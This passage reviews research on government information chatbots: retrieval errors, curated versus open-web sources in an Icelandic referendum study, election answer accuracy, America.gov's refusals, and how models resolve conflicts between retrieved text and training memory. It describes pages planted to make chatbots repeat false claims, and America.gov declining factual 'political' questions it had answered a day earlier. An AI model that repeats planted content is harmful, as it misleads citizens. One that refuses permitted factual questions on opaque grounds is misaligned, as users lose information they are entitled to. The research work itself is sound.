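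Finding the right passage was fairly easy in this test. Each question came from one of the collection's 5,358 passages, and the best search put that passage in its top ten results 99% of the time. Real users also ask questions that the guidance does not answer. Feldman and colleagues point out that the multiple-choice options also helped, since a related passage may be enough to rule out the wrong ones. When the models had to write their own answers, at most 64% kept strictly to the relevant passage, though most covered its key points.

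The main difficulty in CIVI was getting the right page to the model. Liu and colleagues took every question that a model had got wrong with agentic search, turned search off and gave the model the official page the question was based on. Each model then corrected more than 95% of its errors. If their other answers had stayed right, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have scored about 99% and the weakest model about 97%.

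### Four ways to get an answer wrong

The same rerun is the first step of ARISE, Liu and colleagues' procedure for sorting errors. If the model is still wrong when given the correct page, they count the error as a misunderstanding. If it is now right, they read the log of its original search to find out what went wrong.

One of the real questions asks when a child at secondary school in Australia can still qualify for the Child Care Subsidy. According to the official page, the child must need supervision and be either 13 or under, or 14 to 18 with a disability. Suppose a model chooses only the option for older children with a disability. This incomplete answer could end up in any of the four categories:

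| Type of error | Average share of errors | What happened in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Search bypassed | 34.5% | The model did not search and answered from memory |
| Page not found | 37.6% | The model searched, but its results did not include the official page |
| Page found but answer wrong | About 25% | The results included the official page, but the model still left out the younger children |
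| Page misunderstood | 2% to 5%, depending on the model | The model left them out again when it had the official page and no search |

GPT-5.4 made a real error in interpreting this page. It quoted both conditions correctly but chose two options, the one for disabled children aged 14 to 18 and a wrong one for any child aged 13 to 18 who needs supervision. In a chat, a parent who read the whole explanation would have found the right rule, so part of this error comes from the test format.

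The first two types make up 72.1% of errors on average, from 48.9% for DeepSeek V3.2 to 92.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. Liu and colleagues attribute these errors to retrieval "rather than to gaps in the models' parametric knowledge". This is only partly right for the bypassed searches, because a model that skips the search and answers wrongly also has a gap in its memory. A search might not have helped either, since the model could have missed the relevant page.

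The share of pages not found may also be too high, because ARISE looks for the exact web address of the page behind the question. If a model reads the same rule on another official page and misapplies it, the error still counts as a page not found. But the results often included unofficial material. On average, roughly a third of the pages the models cited were not on a responsible government's website.

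Each type of error needs a different fix. A deployer can keep the model from skipping the search by making the software search before every answer, as GOV.UK Chat does for questions about guidance. A better index or better queries should help the search miss fewer pages. Neither fix would do much about the remaining quarter or so of errors, where the model had the right page and still got the answer wrong.

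### Why Claude Haiku 4.5 came first and last

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest mean score in CitizenQuery-UK and the lowest in CIVI, where it answered only 45.5% of questions correctly. Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chat model also appear in both benchmarks. The order of the three models was Haiku, Gemini, GPT-5.2 in CitizenQuery-UK and the reverse in CIVI.

Much of this probably comes from the scoring. Suppose a question has two right answers, and a model gives both along with a wrong one. It would score zero on CIVI but 0.8 under F1@K, because its precision would be 2/3 and its recall 1. Long answers are also more likely to cover every fact in the reference, and extra claims don't lower recall. This helps Haiku, which made more surplus claims than any other model. If Haiku also tends to choose too many options in a multiple-choice test, that habit would sharply lower its CIVI score.

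Haiku's lead in CitizenQuery-UK also depends on using the mean. ChatGPT 5.2 had a higher median, but Haiku had fewer very low scores. Long answers seldom score near zero because they usually include at least something from the reference.

The subject matter also differs, because CitizenQuery-UK uses one well-known national website, while about a third of CIVI's questions concern local government in three other countries. Haiku's accuracy was 22.5 points lower on local questions than on national ones, the largest drop of any model. Haiku searched on at least 99% of questions, so a lack of searching cannot explain its result. Nobody has run Haiku on one set of questions under both scoring rules, so the size of each effect is unknown.

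### National and local questions

Across the ten models in CIVI, average accuracy with search was 65.6% on national questions, 62.6% on state or provincial ones and 56.7% on local ones. The gap between countries was 4.3 points, smaller than the gap between national and local questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that models do worse on local questions because training data contain fewer local sources. This is plausible, since far more people write about a national tax than about one city's rules on clearing snow.

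Some models made up for it by searching more. GPT-5.4 searched on 40% of national questions and 93% of local ones, and did slightly better on the local ones. Gemini 3 Flash searched on only 28% of local questions. But Haiku's large drop shows that even a model that searches every time still has to find the right local page and use it properly.

*LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) reports much lower scores for local knowledge. The study tested older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 14,782 questions about 526 US counties. Gemini 2.5 Pro with search scored highest on questions with answers in words, at 56.8%. Many of the questions come from local news and Reddit and are unrelated to public services, so the results are only indirect evidence about government chatbots.

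Web search had mixed effects. Gao and colleagues report that it improved Gemini's accuracy by 13.6 points, but this figure matches a comparison with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by 4.3 points, from 52.5%. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 47.0% to 35.6% with search, and it left more questions unanswered.

Models did even worse on numerical questions, such as a county's median household income, where an answer counted as correct if it was within 2% of the true figure. GPT-4.1 answered 6.2% correctly from memory and 15.5% with search, and no other model did better. The true figures came from the census and other official statistics, and an ordinary database query would have returned them exactly.

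## Which sources a public chatbot should draw on

CIVI showed that models that search the open web often cite unofficial pages. A public deployer can prevent this by limiting the chatbot to a curated collection, but then the chatbot can't answer questions on subjects the collection leaves out. Researchers in Iceland measured both sides of this choice in 2026, before a national referendum.

### The Evrópuvefur comparison

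Evrópuvefur is an Icelandic website that answers questions about the European Union (EU). The University of Iceland runs it with government funding but keeps editorial control. The site was preparing to relaunch with AI-generated answers before the referendum of 29 August 2026 on whether Iceland should resume talks on joining the EU. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of the AI system.

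One version searched about 670 articles from Evrópuvefur's archive, all written by experts and approved by editors. The other searched the open web. Both used Google's Gemini models. A language model wrote 287 questions based on material from esbvaktin.is, a fact-checking project about the referendum, and both versions answered all of them. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the 574 answers, some more than once, for a total of 551 evaluations. They judged each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria and could also flag any cited source as unfit.

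The web version answered the question in 91.5% of its evaluations and the curated version in 48.5%. But the reviewers flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers they examined (65 of 187), compared with 6% of the curated answers (16 of 262).

These two flag rates are not directly comparable. Reviewers could flag a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant, but they could flag an archive article only as outdated, because editors had already vetted it. The web rate also looks worse per answer than per source, because the reviewed web answers cited about six sources each. Reviewers flagged roughly 10% of those citations.

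Reviewers raised 110 flags on web sources, 87 of them for untrustworthiness. In their comments, they objected most often to partisan outlets, opinion pieces and second-hand reports where the original was available. Some also complained about broken links and paywalls, and one called strange formatting "always a sign of unreliability". Two reviewers independently flagged a source on only six answers, so the study cannot show how consistent these judgments are.

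Web answers with a flagged source were about as likely as the others to address the question, and the difference in how well they read was small enough to be due to chance. But reviewers considered only 47% of them publishable with minor edits, compared with 81% of the others. Someone who reads only the answer would probably not notice that its sources are weak.

### Why the curated collection fell short

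The archive dates from 2011 to 2013, when Iceland was last negotiating with the EU, and nobody has updated it since. Many of the 287 questions were about the debate in 2026. Under the system's instructions, the model had to say when the articles did not contain enough information, and it usually did. Of the curated answers that failed to address the question, 87% contained such a disclaimer. The disclaimer appeared in 70% of all curated answers, so reviewers must have accepted many answers that combined some information with a disclaimer.

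Abstaining also cost the curated version points on other criteria, since an answer that only reports a lack of information is hardly publishable. Einarsson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only the evaluations in which the reviewer thought the system had answered the question:

| Criterion | Curated, all | Web, all | Curated, answered only | Web, answered only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
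| Factually accurate | 71% | 81% | 89% | 85% |
| Reads well in Icelandic | 85% | 79% | 92% | 81% |
| Publishable with minor edits | 52% | 67% | 87% | 72% |

The curated version now leads on all three measures, although its lead in accuracy could be due to chance. But the comparison favors it, because it excludes the questions it couldn't answer from the archive and keeps nearly all the questions the web version was asked. Reviewers saw both versions' responses to 179 questions. The web version answered 82 that the curated version did not, and the reverse happened only 8 times.

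It is better for a public-service chatbot to admit it can't answer than to guess confidently, but one that answers only half of its questions is not much use during a referendum campaign. The obvious remedy is to update the archive. Einarsson and colleagues also suggest letting the web version search it, after some reviewers noticed that Evrópuvefur had a better article than the page cited. The researchers had left the site off the web version's list of trusted sources to test the rest of the web.

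### A list in the prompt and a filter in code

That list contained nearly 100 web domains, including those of EU institutions, Iceland's parliament and several news outlets. The model was instructed to prefer them to blogs, opinion columns and social media. To measure the effect, Einarsson and colleagues ran all 287 questions twice more, once with the list and its accompanying advice and once without. With them, 21% of 1,183 citations went to a listed domain, compared with 12% of 1,330 without them.

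The experiment does not show why the effect was so small, but there are some likely reasons. The list is only part of the model's input, like GOV.UK Chat's instruction to ignore training data, and does not restrict the search tool. The model was supposed to cite only pages the tool had returned. The instructions also allowed other reputable sources when the listed ones were inadequate. Many of the questions were about arguments within Iceland, which the websites of EU institutions and foreign governments are unlikely to cover well. A citation outside the list isn't necessarily bad, so the 79% is not an error rate.

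A filter enforced in code removes pages before the model receives them. A simple version keeps a page if its host name is identical to a listed domain or ends with a dot followed by that domain. If europa.eu is on the list, this rule keeps ec.europa.eu but rejects europa.eu.example.com, which the owner of example.com could create. Every page the model receives then comes from a listed domain, but the software should still check the links in the finished answer, since the model could produce an unlisted address from memory.

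Mistakes in a source list do more harm when a strict filter enforces it. Evrópuvefur's list omitted RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. RÚV received 50 citations in each run, with and without the list, and a filter would have removed them all. Yet the list included the website of European Movement Ireland, a pro-EU organisation, among its reputable news outlets.

A domain filter also cannot allow a source for one purpose and exclude it for another. The instructions allowed Wikipedia "for orientation only" and party websites only as evidence of a party's own position. One reviewer rejected a source where the answer used it for facts but approved of it where the answer described public debate. A filter can exclude unsuitable sites, and an instruction can then guide the choice among the rest.

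Deployers also need to check what their live system cites. The version the students reviewed never cited RÚV in 287 web answers, although the experiment used the same model and search tool and almost the same instructions. The main known differences were the format of the model's citation list and a few days between the runs.

### Planted pages

Open web search also lets strangers influence a public chatbot. Einarsson and colleagues describe a journalist who posted an invented claim on a personal web page, which well-known AI assistants repeated as fact within a day. They also cite a 2025 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which leading chatbots repeated claims from a Kremlin-linked network in a third of the tested responses. The network published millions of articles a year, which few people read and which seemed to be aimed at machines.

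Follow-up research attributes such citations mainly to data voids, which are subjects with little reliable coverage for a search to find. Small languages have many data voids, and an attacker needs fewer pages to dominate the results in them. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies threats to democracy, asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine. Almost a fifth of the answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state, according to Mediaconnect's press release *Talking Points* (2025). That figure probably includes answers that cited such a source only to report Russia's position.

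A curated collection keeps planted pages out as long as its editors vet what goes in. A domain filter offers weaker protection if its list of allowed sites includes ones that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia.

### When official pages are outdated or disagree

ISD also tested chatbots on US elections, and several of the chatbots' errors involved official rules that had been replaced. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) collected 2,400 answers in June 2026 from six models with web search available. For each of ten states, they wrote 15 routine questions about voting, such as "Can I vote by mail in Arizona?", and five leading questions based on disputed claims. They asked each question in both English and Spanish.

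On the routine questions in English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, and 12% were outdated or wrong. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst, with 61%. These figures probably overstate the problem nationally, because ISD picked states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or past controversies. ISD also asked each question only once per model and language.

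In Spanish, 55% of answers were accurate and complete. Compared with English, GPT-5.5's score fell by 7 points to 82%, and Muse Spark's fell by 23 points to 38%. Missing details accounted for nearly two-thirds of the overall decline, although the Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones. The share of outdated or wrong answers rose from 12% to 18%. A service that tests its chatbot only in the majority language could miss a serious weakness.

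Citing more government pages did not make a model more accurate. Gemini 3.5 Flash came second in English with 84%, though government sources made up only 38% of its citations on routine questions, compared with 95% of GPT-5.5's. Citing a source at all mattered more. Only a third of answers without a citation were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were.

An Arizona deadline shows how an official rule can mislead. If the signature on a postal ballot does not match the voter's record, the voter has a few days to confirm the signature. The limit used to be five business days after an election for federal office, but a temporary law changed it to five calendar days for the 2024 to 2026 elections. Every model except Gemini gave the old deadline. For the 3 November 2026 election, a voter who relied on it would have thought the deadline was Tuesday 10 November, when it was actually Sunday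 8 November.

Ranking pages by publication date would not fully solve this. The law is temporary, so the older rule may apply again after 2026 unless legislators act. An index needs to record when each rule applies as well as the page's publication date.

Sometimes one official source overrides another. A court ruled in 2025 that Pennsylvania officials cannot reject a postal ballot solely because the voter left the date off the envelope or got it wrong. All six models gave the old rule in at least one language. A chatbot that retrieves both the ruling and an old instruction to voters has to follow the ruling. The deployer can help by labelling documents with their legal status or removing pages that a ruling has overridden.

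de la Fuente and colleagues advise election officials to look for stale pages, old PDFs and material from past elections that is still online. Such a clean-up would help people who read the official websites as well. It would also make it safer to send users there, which chatbots don't do reliably. The States United Democracy Center (2026) examined nearly 1,000 AI answers about elections from late 2025 and early 2026, and fewer than half directed voters to their state's official election website.

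The models handled disputed claims better than routine questions. They refuted the false or misleading claim in 91% of answers in English and 89% in Spanish, and very rarely endorsed it. Most models did worse on subjects that fact-checkers had covered less. For example, only Grok refuted the claim about the illegal collection of ballots in North Carolina.

### America.gov

On 29 September 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot meant to be a single entry point to federal services. Stan (2026) reported in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* that it draws its answers from about 29,000 government websites and links to the pages behind each one. The White House's National Design Studio built the site, and the General Services Administration (GSA), a federal agency, runs it. The chatbot uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok.

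On the first day, Associated Press reporters asked the chatbot about several subjects on which President Donald Trump disputes the official record (Weissert, 2026, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*). It replied that official sources do not show that widespread fraud changed the result of the 2020 election, and that recent global warming is largely due to human emissions. It also called the Pentagon the headquarters of the Department of Defense, although Trump had signed an order in 2025 to rebrand the department as the Department of War.

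While Trump was still speaking at the launch, the chatbot began to decline "political questions", including whether he had been impeached or convicted of felonies. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that at about 9:15 am the next day, the chatbot refused to tell an Axios reporter who had won in 2020, but it told a colleague in Arkansas that Joe Biden had. By the time the article appeared that afternoon, the chatbot was answering the reporter again. The same day, it declined a question from AFP about fraud in the 2020 election but still cited official price data against Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, according to AFP's report in The Straits Times, *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

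Officials did not explain the changes. The White House said that America.gov "will continue to be updated" to provide accurate and reliable federal information. The GSA did not immediately respond to Axios's questions about the chatbot's guardrails, the rules that limit what it will answer. The headline on Weissert's article blamed the White House, but AFP reported that it was unclear whether the administration had changed any settings.

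Experts who spoke to Lotz suggested several possible causes. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, said that factual questions on charged subjects may be so close to what the model treats as political that chance decides the response. Gemini and Grok may also handle them differently, and the site can reuse stored answers for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that it could be chance but said the guardrails could also be steering answers towards what the president or his party wants. The public evidence does not show which explanation is right.

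These refusals, whatever their cause, differed from the disclaimers in Iceland, where Evrópuvefur's archive often lacked the answer. A day before refusing these questions, America.gov had answered them from official sources. Users could not tell from the refusals whether someone had changed a rule or the model had classified their question differently. A public deployer could reduce this uncertainty by publishing its rules on which subjects the chatbot declines and recording each change.

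### Who should choose the sources

The main argument for restricting sources is that people expect a public body to take responsibility for what its chatbot tells them. It cannot take responsibility for the whole web, which changes constantly and contains pages planted to mislead. The Icelandic experiment also suggests that asking a model to prefer good sources has little effect. A fixed collection is easier to inspect, and somebody can correct any mistakes in it.

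The argument against an approved list of sources is that choosing them is itself a form of editorial control. Einarsson and colleagues warn that such a list concentrates power in whoever maintains it, which is an uncomfortable role for a public body and conflicts with open access to information. People also disagree about what makes a source trustworthy. The researchers acknowledge that their Icelandic reviewers, who were specialists in European affairs, could be seen as pro-EU. Even if every source is sound, an answer can present only one side, so the researchers also recommend checking answers for balance.

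The objection is much weaker when the public body decides the matter itself. HMRC decides whether a pensioner has to repay the Winter Fuel Payment, so a chatbot loses little by ignoring blogs about it. Official sources are less adequate for judging whether a government's policy worked or whether Iceland should join the EU, because the government has a stake in the answer. Its pages are good evidence of its position, but people also need independent sources. An editorially independent service such as Evrópuvefur is better placed than a ministry to choose them.

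A deployer can also make its choice of sources more open by publishing the list, letting users decide which kinds of site to search, or having independent experts label sources without giving the experts a veto. Einarsson and colleagues discuss similar options but have not tested whether these options change how people use the answers. For a service that explains benefits or tax, the stronger case is for an enforced limit to current official sources, provided that the list is public and the chatbot tells users when those sources do not contain the answer.

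## What happens when the retrieved text contradicts the model's memory

Limiting a chatbot to current official pages does not guarantee a current answer, because the model may have learned an older rule in training. Researchers use the term "knowledge conflict" for a contradiction between retrieved text and what the model learned in training (its parametric knowledge), or between two retrieved texts. Many also include contradictions within the model's own memory. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, take these three categories from a 2024 survey by Xu and colleagues.

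| Kind of conflict | Example with the Winter Fuel Payment |
|---|---|
| Text against memory | The retrieved guide gives the £35,000 rule, but the model's training ended in March 2025 and taught it that only people on certain benefits qualify |
| Text against text | The search returns the current guide and a press release from 2024 about the benefits-only rule |
| Memory against memory | The training text contained both the universal rule and the benefits-only rule, so the model answers "yes" to "Do all pensioners get it?" and also to "Do I need Pension Credit to get it?" |

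Several kinds of conflict can occur at once. The 2024 press release contradicts the current guide but agrees with what the March 2025 model learned. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) names updated information as a common cause of conflict between text and memory, so any service whose rules change every year should expect such conflicts.

### Experiments with altered documents

To study these conflicts, researchers change a fact in a document and see whether the model's answer changes too. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) started with questions that a model answered correctly from the original document. They replaced the answer in the document with another name, place, date or number and asked again. In their opening example, "Germany" is replaced with "Taiwan" as the country the United States declared war on in 1917, but the model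 still answers "Germany".

They measured this with the memorisation ratio:

memorisation ratio = old answers / (old answers + new answers)

An old answer is the original one, and a new answer is the one in the altered document. If a model gives 30 old answers, 50 new ones and 20 that match neither, the ratio of old answers to old and new answers combined is 30/80 = 37.5%.

Longpre and colleagues tested T5, a language model they had trained to answer questions from documents. The version trained on general questions gave the old answer instead of the one in the document up to 20% of the time, depending on the test set, and the version trained on questions about news articles did so up to 75% of the time. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, the rate rose with model size, from under 15% for the smallest model to at least 50% for the largest.

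Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, blamed much of this on crude editing. If someone replaces "Washington D.C." with "London" in a sentence about the American capital that also mentions the Washington Monument, the monument still points to the original answer. Xie and colleagues instead had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting a wrong answer. They also discarded questions on which a model's remembered answer was not firm.

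When GPT-4 had two passages that contradicted its memory and none that supported it, it kept its remembered answer only 9% of the time, compared with 65% when it had one passage on each side. An outdated page is therefore more harmful than it looks, because it can support a model's outdated memory. A model trained on the old rule will probably follow the current Winter Fuel Payment guide if that is the only text on eligibility. If the search also returns the 2024 press release, both that text and the model's training favour the old rule.

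A model that ignored every document would get top marks on a test containing only wrong documents. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) therefore also included cases where the document was right and the model's memory was wrong. They wrote 1,294 questions on drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, and altered the answers to varying degrees, for example by multiplying a number by between 0.1 and 10.

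GPT-4o and Claude Opus were both much more likely to copy an error from a retrieved document than to ignore a correction. When the document was wrong and the model's memory was right, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus did so 31% of the time. When the document was right and the model's memory was wrong, both models gave the document's answer about 90% of the time and kept their own only 4% of the time.

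### Newer models

Newer models follow a single text even more readily. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence before each of 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film. GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 98.4% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 99.1%. When each model first answered from memory and then received the same sentence as a new source that disagreed, the rates fell to 84.0% and 85.1%. A chatbot that has already stated an old rule could therefore be slightly less likely to follow a page it retrieves later.

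Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 followed instructions about which source to use less reliably. They first identified the model's remembered answer by asking the same question in several ways, then gave it passages that agreed or disagreed with that answer. When told to use only the passage, the model was about 31 points less accurate with implausible contradicting passages than with agreeing ones. When told to use only its memory, it was 89.2% accurate with an agreeing passage but 33.7% accurate with a plausible contradicting one.

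These results are compatible, because a single sentence about a little-known film gives a model little reason to answer differently, whereas some of the implausible passages were absurd. One attributed the grooves on a moon of Mars to a dance party. Official guidance is rarely absurd, so the 31-point loss probably overstates the problem for a public service. But the study shows that models do not reliably follow an instruction to use only one kind of knowledge, whichever kind it is, which is relevant to GOV.UK Chat's instruction to ignore training data.

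Conflicts made little difference when the model only had to copy the relevant sentence from the passage. A public service could therefore try having the model quote the rule from the guide before applying it to the user's case. Sun and colleagues also found that repeating the passage in the input helped with questions that depended on the passage.

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models' answers mention a conflict between a document and the model's memory. The researchers recorded the reasoning and answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models. They created documents that contradicted 86 facts from psychology, economics and health. Without a document, every model had given each fact correctly at least 80% of the time.

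In multiple-choice tests on these and two older sets of altered documents, only about a third of responses pointed out the conflict. Gemini and the open models mentioned it more often in their reasoning than in the explanation for the user. Many chat services hide the reasoning, so a user might never learn that the model had detected the conflict.

Luo and colleagues then gave the models realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet from a document with a false claim. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more of the high-stakes tasks than the other models, while GPT-5.4 usually did the task and was the most likely to correct the claim. The researchers used no system prompt (the standing instructions that a deployer gives a model), so a public service might get better results by telling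 the model to flag conflicts.

In most of these experiments, following the text counts as a failure because the researchers have made the text false. When the official page is current and the model is old, the service needs the model to follow the text. The high rates of copying are therefore mostly helpful for a chatbot with a well-kept collection, but harmful for one that searches the open web.

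### What makes a model follow the text or its memory

Wu and colleagues found that models were less likely to follow a retrieved document when they were more confident in their remembered answer. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to that answer before it received a document. For every 10-point increase in that probability, the share of answers that followed the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

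Models are usually more confident about common facts. Jeripity Venkata used visits to Wikipedia pages as a rough measure of how often a fact appeared in a model's training data. After answering from memory, Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence 85% of the time on the least visited subjects and 54% on the most visited. By the same logic, the main eligibility rule for the Winter Fuel Payment should be harder for retrieved text to override than the rarely mentioned date for care home residents.

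Facts that change or that people dispute may be even harder to override. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that being changeable or disputed was the strongest and most consistent sign that a supplied text would fail to change a model's answer, ahead of the fact's popularity. Jeripity Venkata found no separate effect of how often people had edited a fact's Wikidata entry, but those questions mainly concerned stable facts such as a book's author. Benefit rules are much more like the changeable facts, so GPT-5.5 and Claude may fall short of their 98% and 99% rates on them.

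Models are less likely to adopt a retrieved value when it is implausible. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4o's remembered maximum dose for one use of the drug olanzapine was 20 mg. It answered 45 mg when the document gave that figure, but went back to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. This tendency is inconsistent, since GPT-4o also accepted a speed skating record that was ten times too slow. It helps even less with outdated public rules, because £500 is as believable as £200 for a heating payment.

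The order of the documents also matters, but the studies disagree about the direction:

- Xie and colleagues found that ChatGPT slightly favoured the first passage, PaLM 2 strongly favoured the last, and GPT-4 hardly reacted to order.
- ConflictBank, a large 2024 dataset that *MillStone* (2025) describes, showed larger models favouring later evidence.
- *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) reports a consistent bias towards earlier evidence across seven models.

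A deployer can't rely on any of these patterns and would have to test its own model with the same passages in different orders.

Adding documents can improve or worsen a model's answers. In *ClashEval*, four extra documents on similar subjects cut the rate at which GPT-4o copied a wrong value from 58% to 38%, but they also lowered Claude Opus's accuracy when it was given a correct document from 94% to 84%. If the extra documents support one answer or the other, models tend to follow the majority. GPT-4 kept its remembered answer 50% of the time when one of three passages supported it and 91% of the time when two did.

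Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organisations, and varied the source named for each fact. The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and both of those to individuals and social media users. But repeating the claim from the less preferred source could reverse the preference, so a model can be swayed by a majority that is only one claim repeated many times. Most models also rarely abstained when given the option, even though nothing in the input could settle the question. A preference for government sources is useful on the open web, but it can't help a model choose between an old and a new GOV.UK page.

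The instructions matter a lot too. The five models Jeripity Venkata tested followed the false sentence almost every time when told to answer only from the document, and between 6% and 71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge. An instruction like GOV.UK Chat's should therefore help a good deal with plausible text, although Sun and colleagues' results show that it can fail.

### Context-aware decoding

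A developer can also change how the software chooses the next token. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, which runs the model twice for every token, once with the retrieved text and once without it. Each run gives every possible token a score, and the software combines the two:

adjusted score = (1 + a) × score with the text − a × score without the text

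This equals the score with the text plus *a* times the change the text caused. The developer chooses *a*. At *a* = 0 the method has no effect, and higher values give the text more influence. Shi and colleagues used *a* = 0.5 for summaries and *a* = 1 for knowledge conflicts.

Suppose that a model is about to state who qualifies for the Winter Fuel Payment and that only two continuations are possible, the old rule and the new one. The probability of the new rule is then e^new / (e^old + e^new), where "old" and "new" stand for the two scores. These scores are invented:

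| | Score of old rule | Score of new rule | Probability of new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the page | 3 | 0 | 0.05 |
| With the page | 2 | 1.5 | 0.38 |
| Adjusted, a = 1 | 2 × 2 − 3 = 1 | 2 × 1.5 − 0 = 3 | 0.88 |

The page makes the new rule far more likely, but the old rule still scores higher. The adjustment doubles the page's effect, which is enough to put the new rule first.

On documents altered as in Longpre and colleagues' study, LLaMA-30B, an early open model, gave the document's answer 37.7% of the time with the method and 9.6% without it. The gain was much smaller for FLAN-T5, which its developers had trained to follow instructions. With the method, the larger version of FLAN-T5 rose from 73.0% to 77.1% on altered documents but fell from 85.5% to 82.5% on unaltered ones. Today's chatbots also run on instruction-trained models, so a deployer should expect a gain closer to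 FLAN-T5's.

The method needs the model's score for every possible token. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) notes that closed commercial models do not give developers these scores. A service that runs an open model on its own computers, like the Lisbon researchers' system for gov.pt, could use the method but would have to run the model twice. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) criticises the method for amplifying the supplied text without dealing with conflicts in it. The formula treats all the retrieved text as one block, so if the text includes both the guide and the old press release, the method may strengthen either rule.

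### Training models to follow the supplied text

Training can have a similar effect without a second run. Longpre and colleagues added altered documents to the training data and trained the model to give the altered answers. Answers from memory were wrong for these documents, so the model had to read them to do well. The memorisation ratio on the original training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy rose from 21.4% to 25.8% on unaltered news questions that the model had not trained on, but fell from 70.9% to 64.9% on the original training questions.

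Later methods compare good and bad answers to the same question. In *SI-FACT*, Fu (2025) had a model generate much of its own training data, which reduced the need for human labels, and then trained it to separate answers that follow the supplied text from answers that do not. With Llama 3 8B, this method scored 6.2% higher than the best competing method on a measure of how often answers drew on the supplied text.

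Reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a reward, can also teach a model to follow a text. But if the reward depends only on the final answer, training also strengthens any reasoning that reaches the right answer without support from the text. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found this effect in small reasoning models. Its method, FaithRL, also scores each step and penalises those that the text does not support.

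Other training can work against these methods. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites evidence that training a model to follow instructions can make it rely less on supplied text that contradicts its memory, and that reasoning models sometimes override explicit instructions in favour of familiar patterns. A deployer that switches to a newer model should therefore retest whether it follows pages that contradict its memory. For public bodies such as GDS, these methods matter mainly when choosing a model.

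### Detecting and reporting a conflict

A model can also compare the text with its memory before it answers. Chen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash state the answer in the text, state its own answer, compare them, identify the claim behind any disagreement and then decide. On 2,250 questions with altered texts, its accuracy rose from 63.0% to 78.1%. Simply telling the model to override the text where it contradicted established facts achieved most of that improvement, with an accuracy of 73.5%.

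The results were weaker for changes of time, the kind of alteration that matters most to public services. Accuracy rose only from 68.8% to 71.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini also wrote the altered texts itself, which may have affected the scores. For three Claude models, the longer procedure added between 2 and 5 points.

*ClashEval* offers a method that needs no extra reasoning. The software generates one answer with the document and one without, and keeps the one in which the model was more confident, after adjusting for how much documents generally raise confidence. This increased GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it also made the model keep a wrong remembered answer in 8.5% of cases instead of 2.1%. That makes the method a poor choice for a service with current pages and an old model.

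Conflicts between retrieved texts are easier to check because the software can compare both texts directly. *ConflictRAG* (2026) compares its method with a system that checks pairs of passages for contradictions and writes the answer from the consistent ones. That system could give an outdated answer if three old pages agree and only the current guide differs.

The safer approach is to identify the kind of conflict first. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) reproduces a prompt by Cattan and colleagues that distinguishes outdated information, misinformation, differences of opinion and complementary answers. Each calls for a different response. If one Winter Fuel Payment page is out of date, the chatbot should give the current rule and perhaps mention the change. If one page covers England and the other Scotland, it should ask where the user lives. The prompt in *From Evidence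 to Judgment* (2025) makes the model assess each document and name the type of conflict before it writes an answer.

Automatic scoring of such answers needs care, because a language model used as a judge may rely on its own memory instead of the reference. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with human raters less often than the humans agreed with each other. In one case, it marked an answer wrong for repeating bad advice on toothache, although its task was to check the answer only against the reference. A judge with an old training cutoff could likewise penalise a chatbot for correctly stating the £35,000 rule.

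### When the text should decide

The main objection to making models follow the retrieved text is that they will also repeat its mistakes. In their harshest test, Chen and colleagues inserted common misconceptions into the text, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered only 15% of the questions correctly. Context-aware decoding has the same weakness, because its formula doesn't account for which rule is true. If the model had learned the current rule and the page were out of date, the scores in the worked example would give the outdated rule a probability of 0.88.

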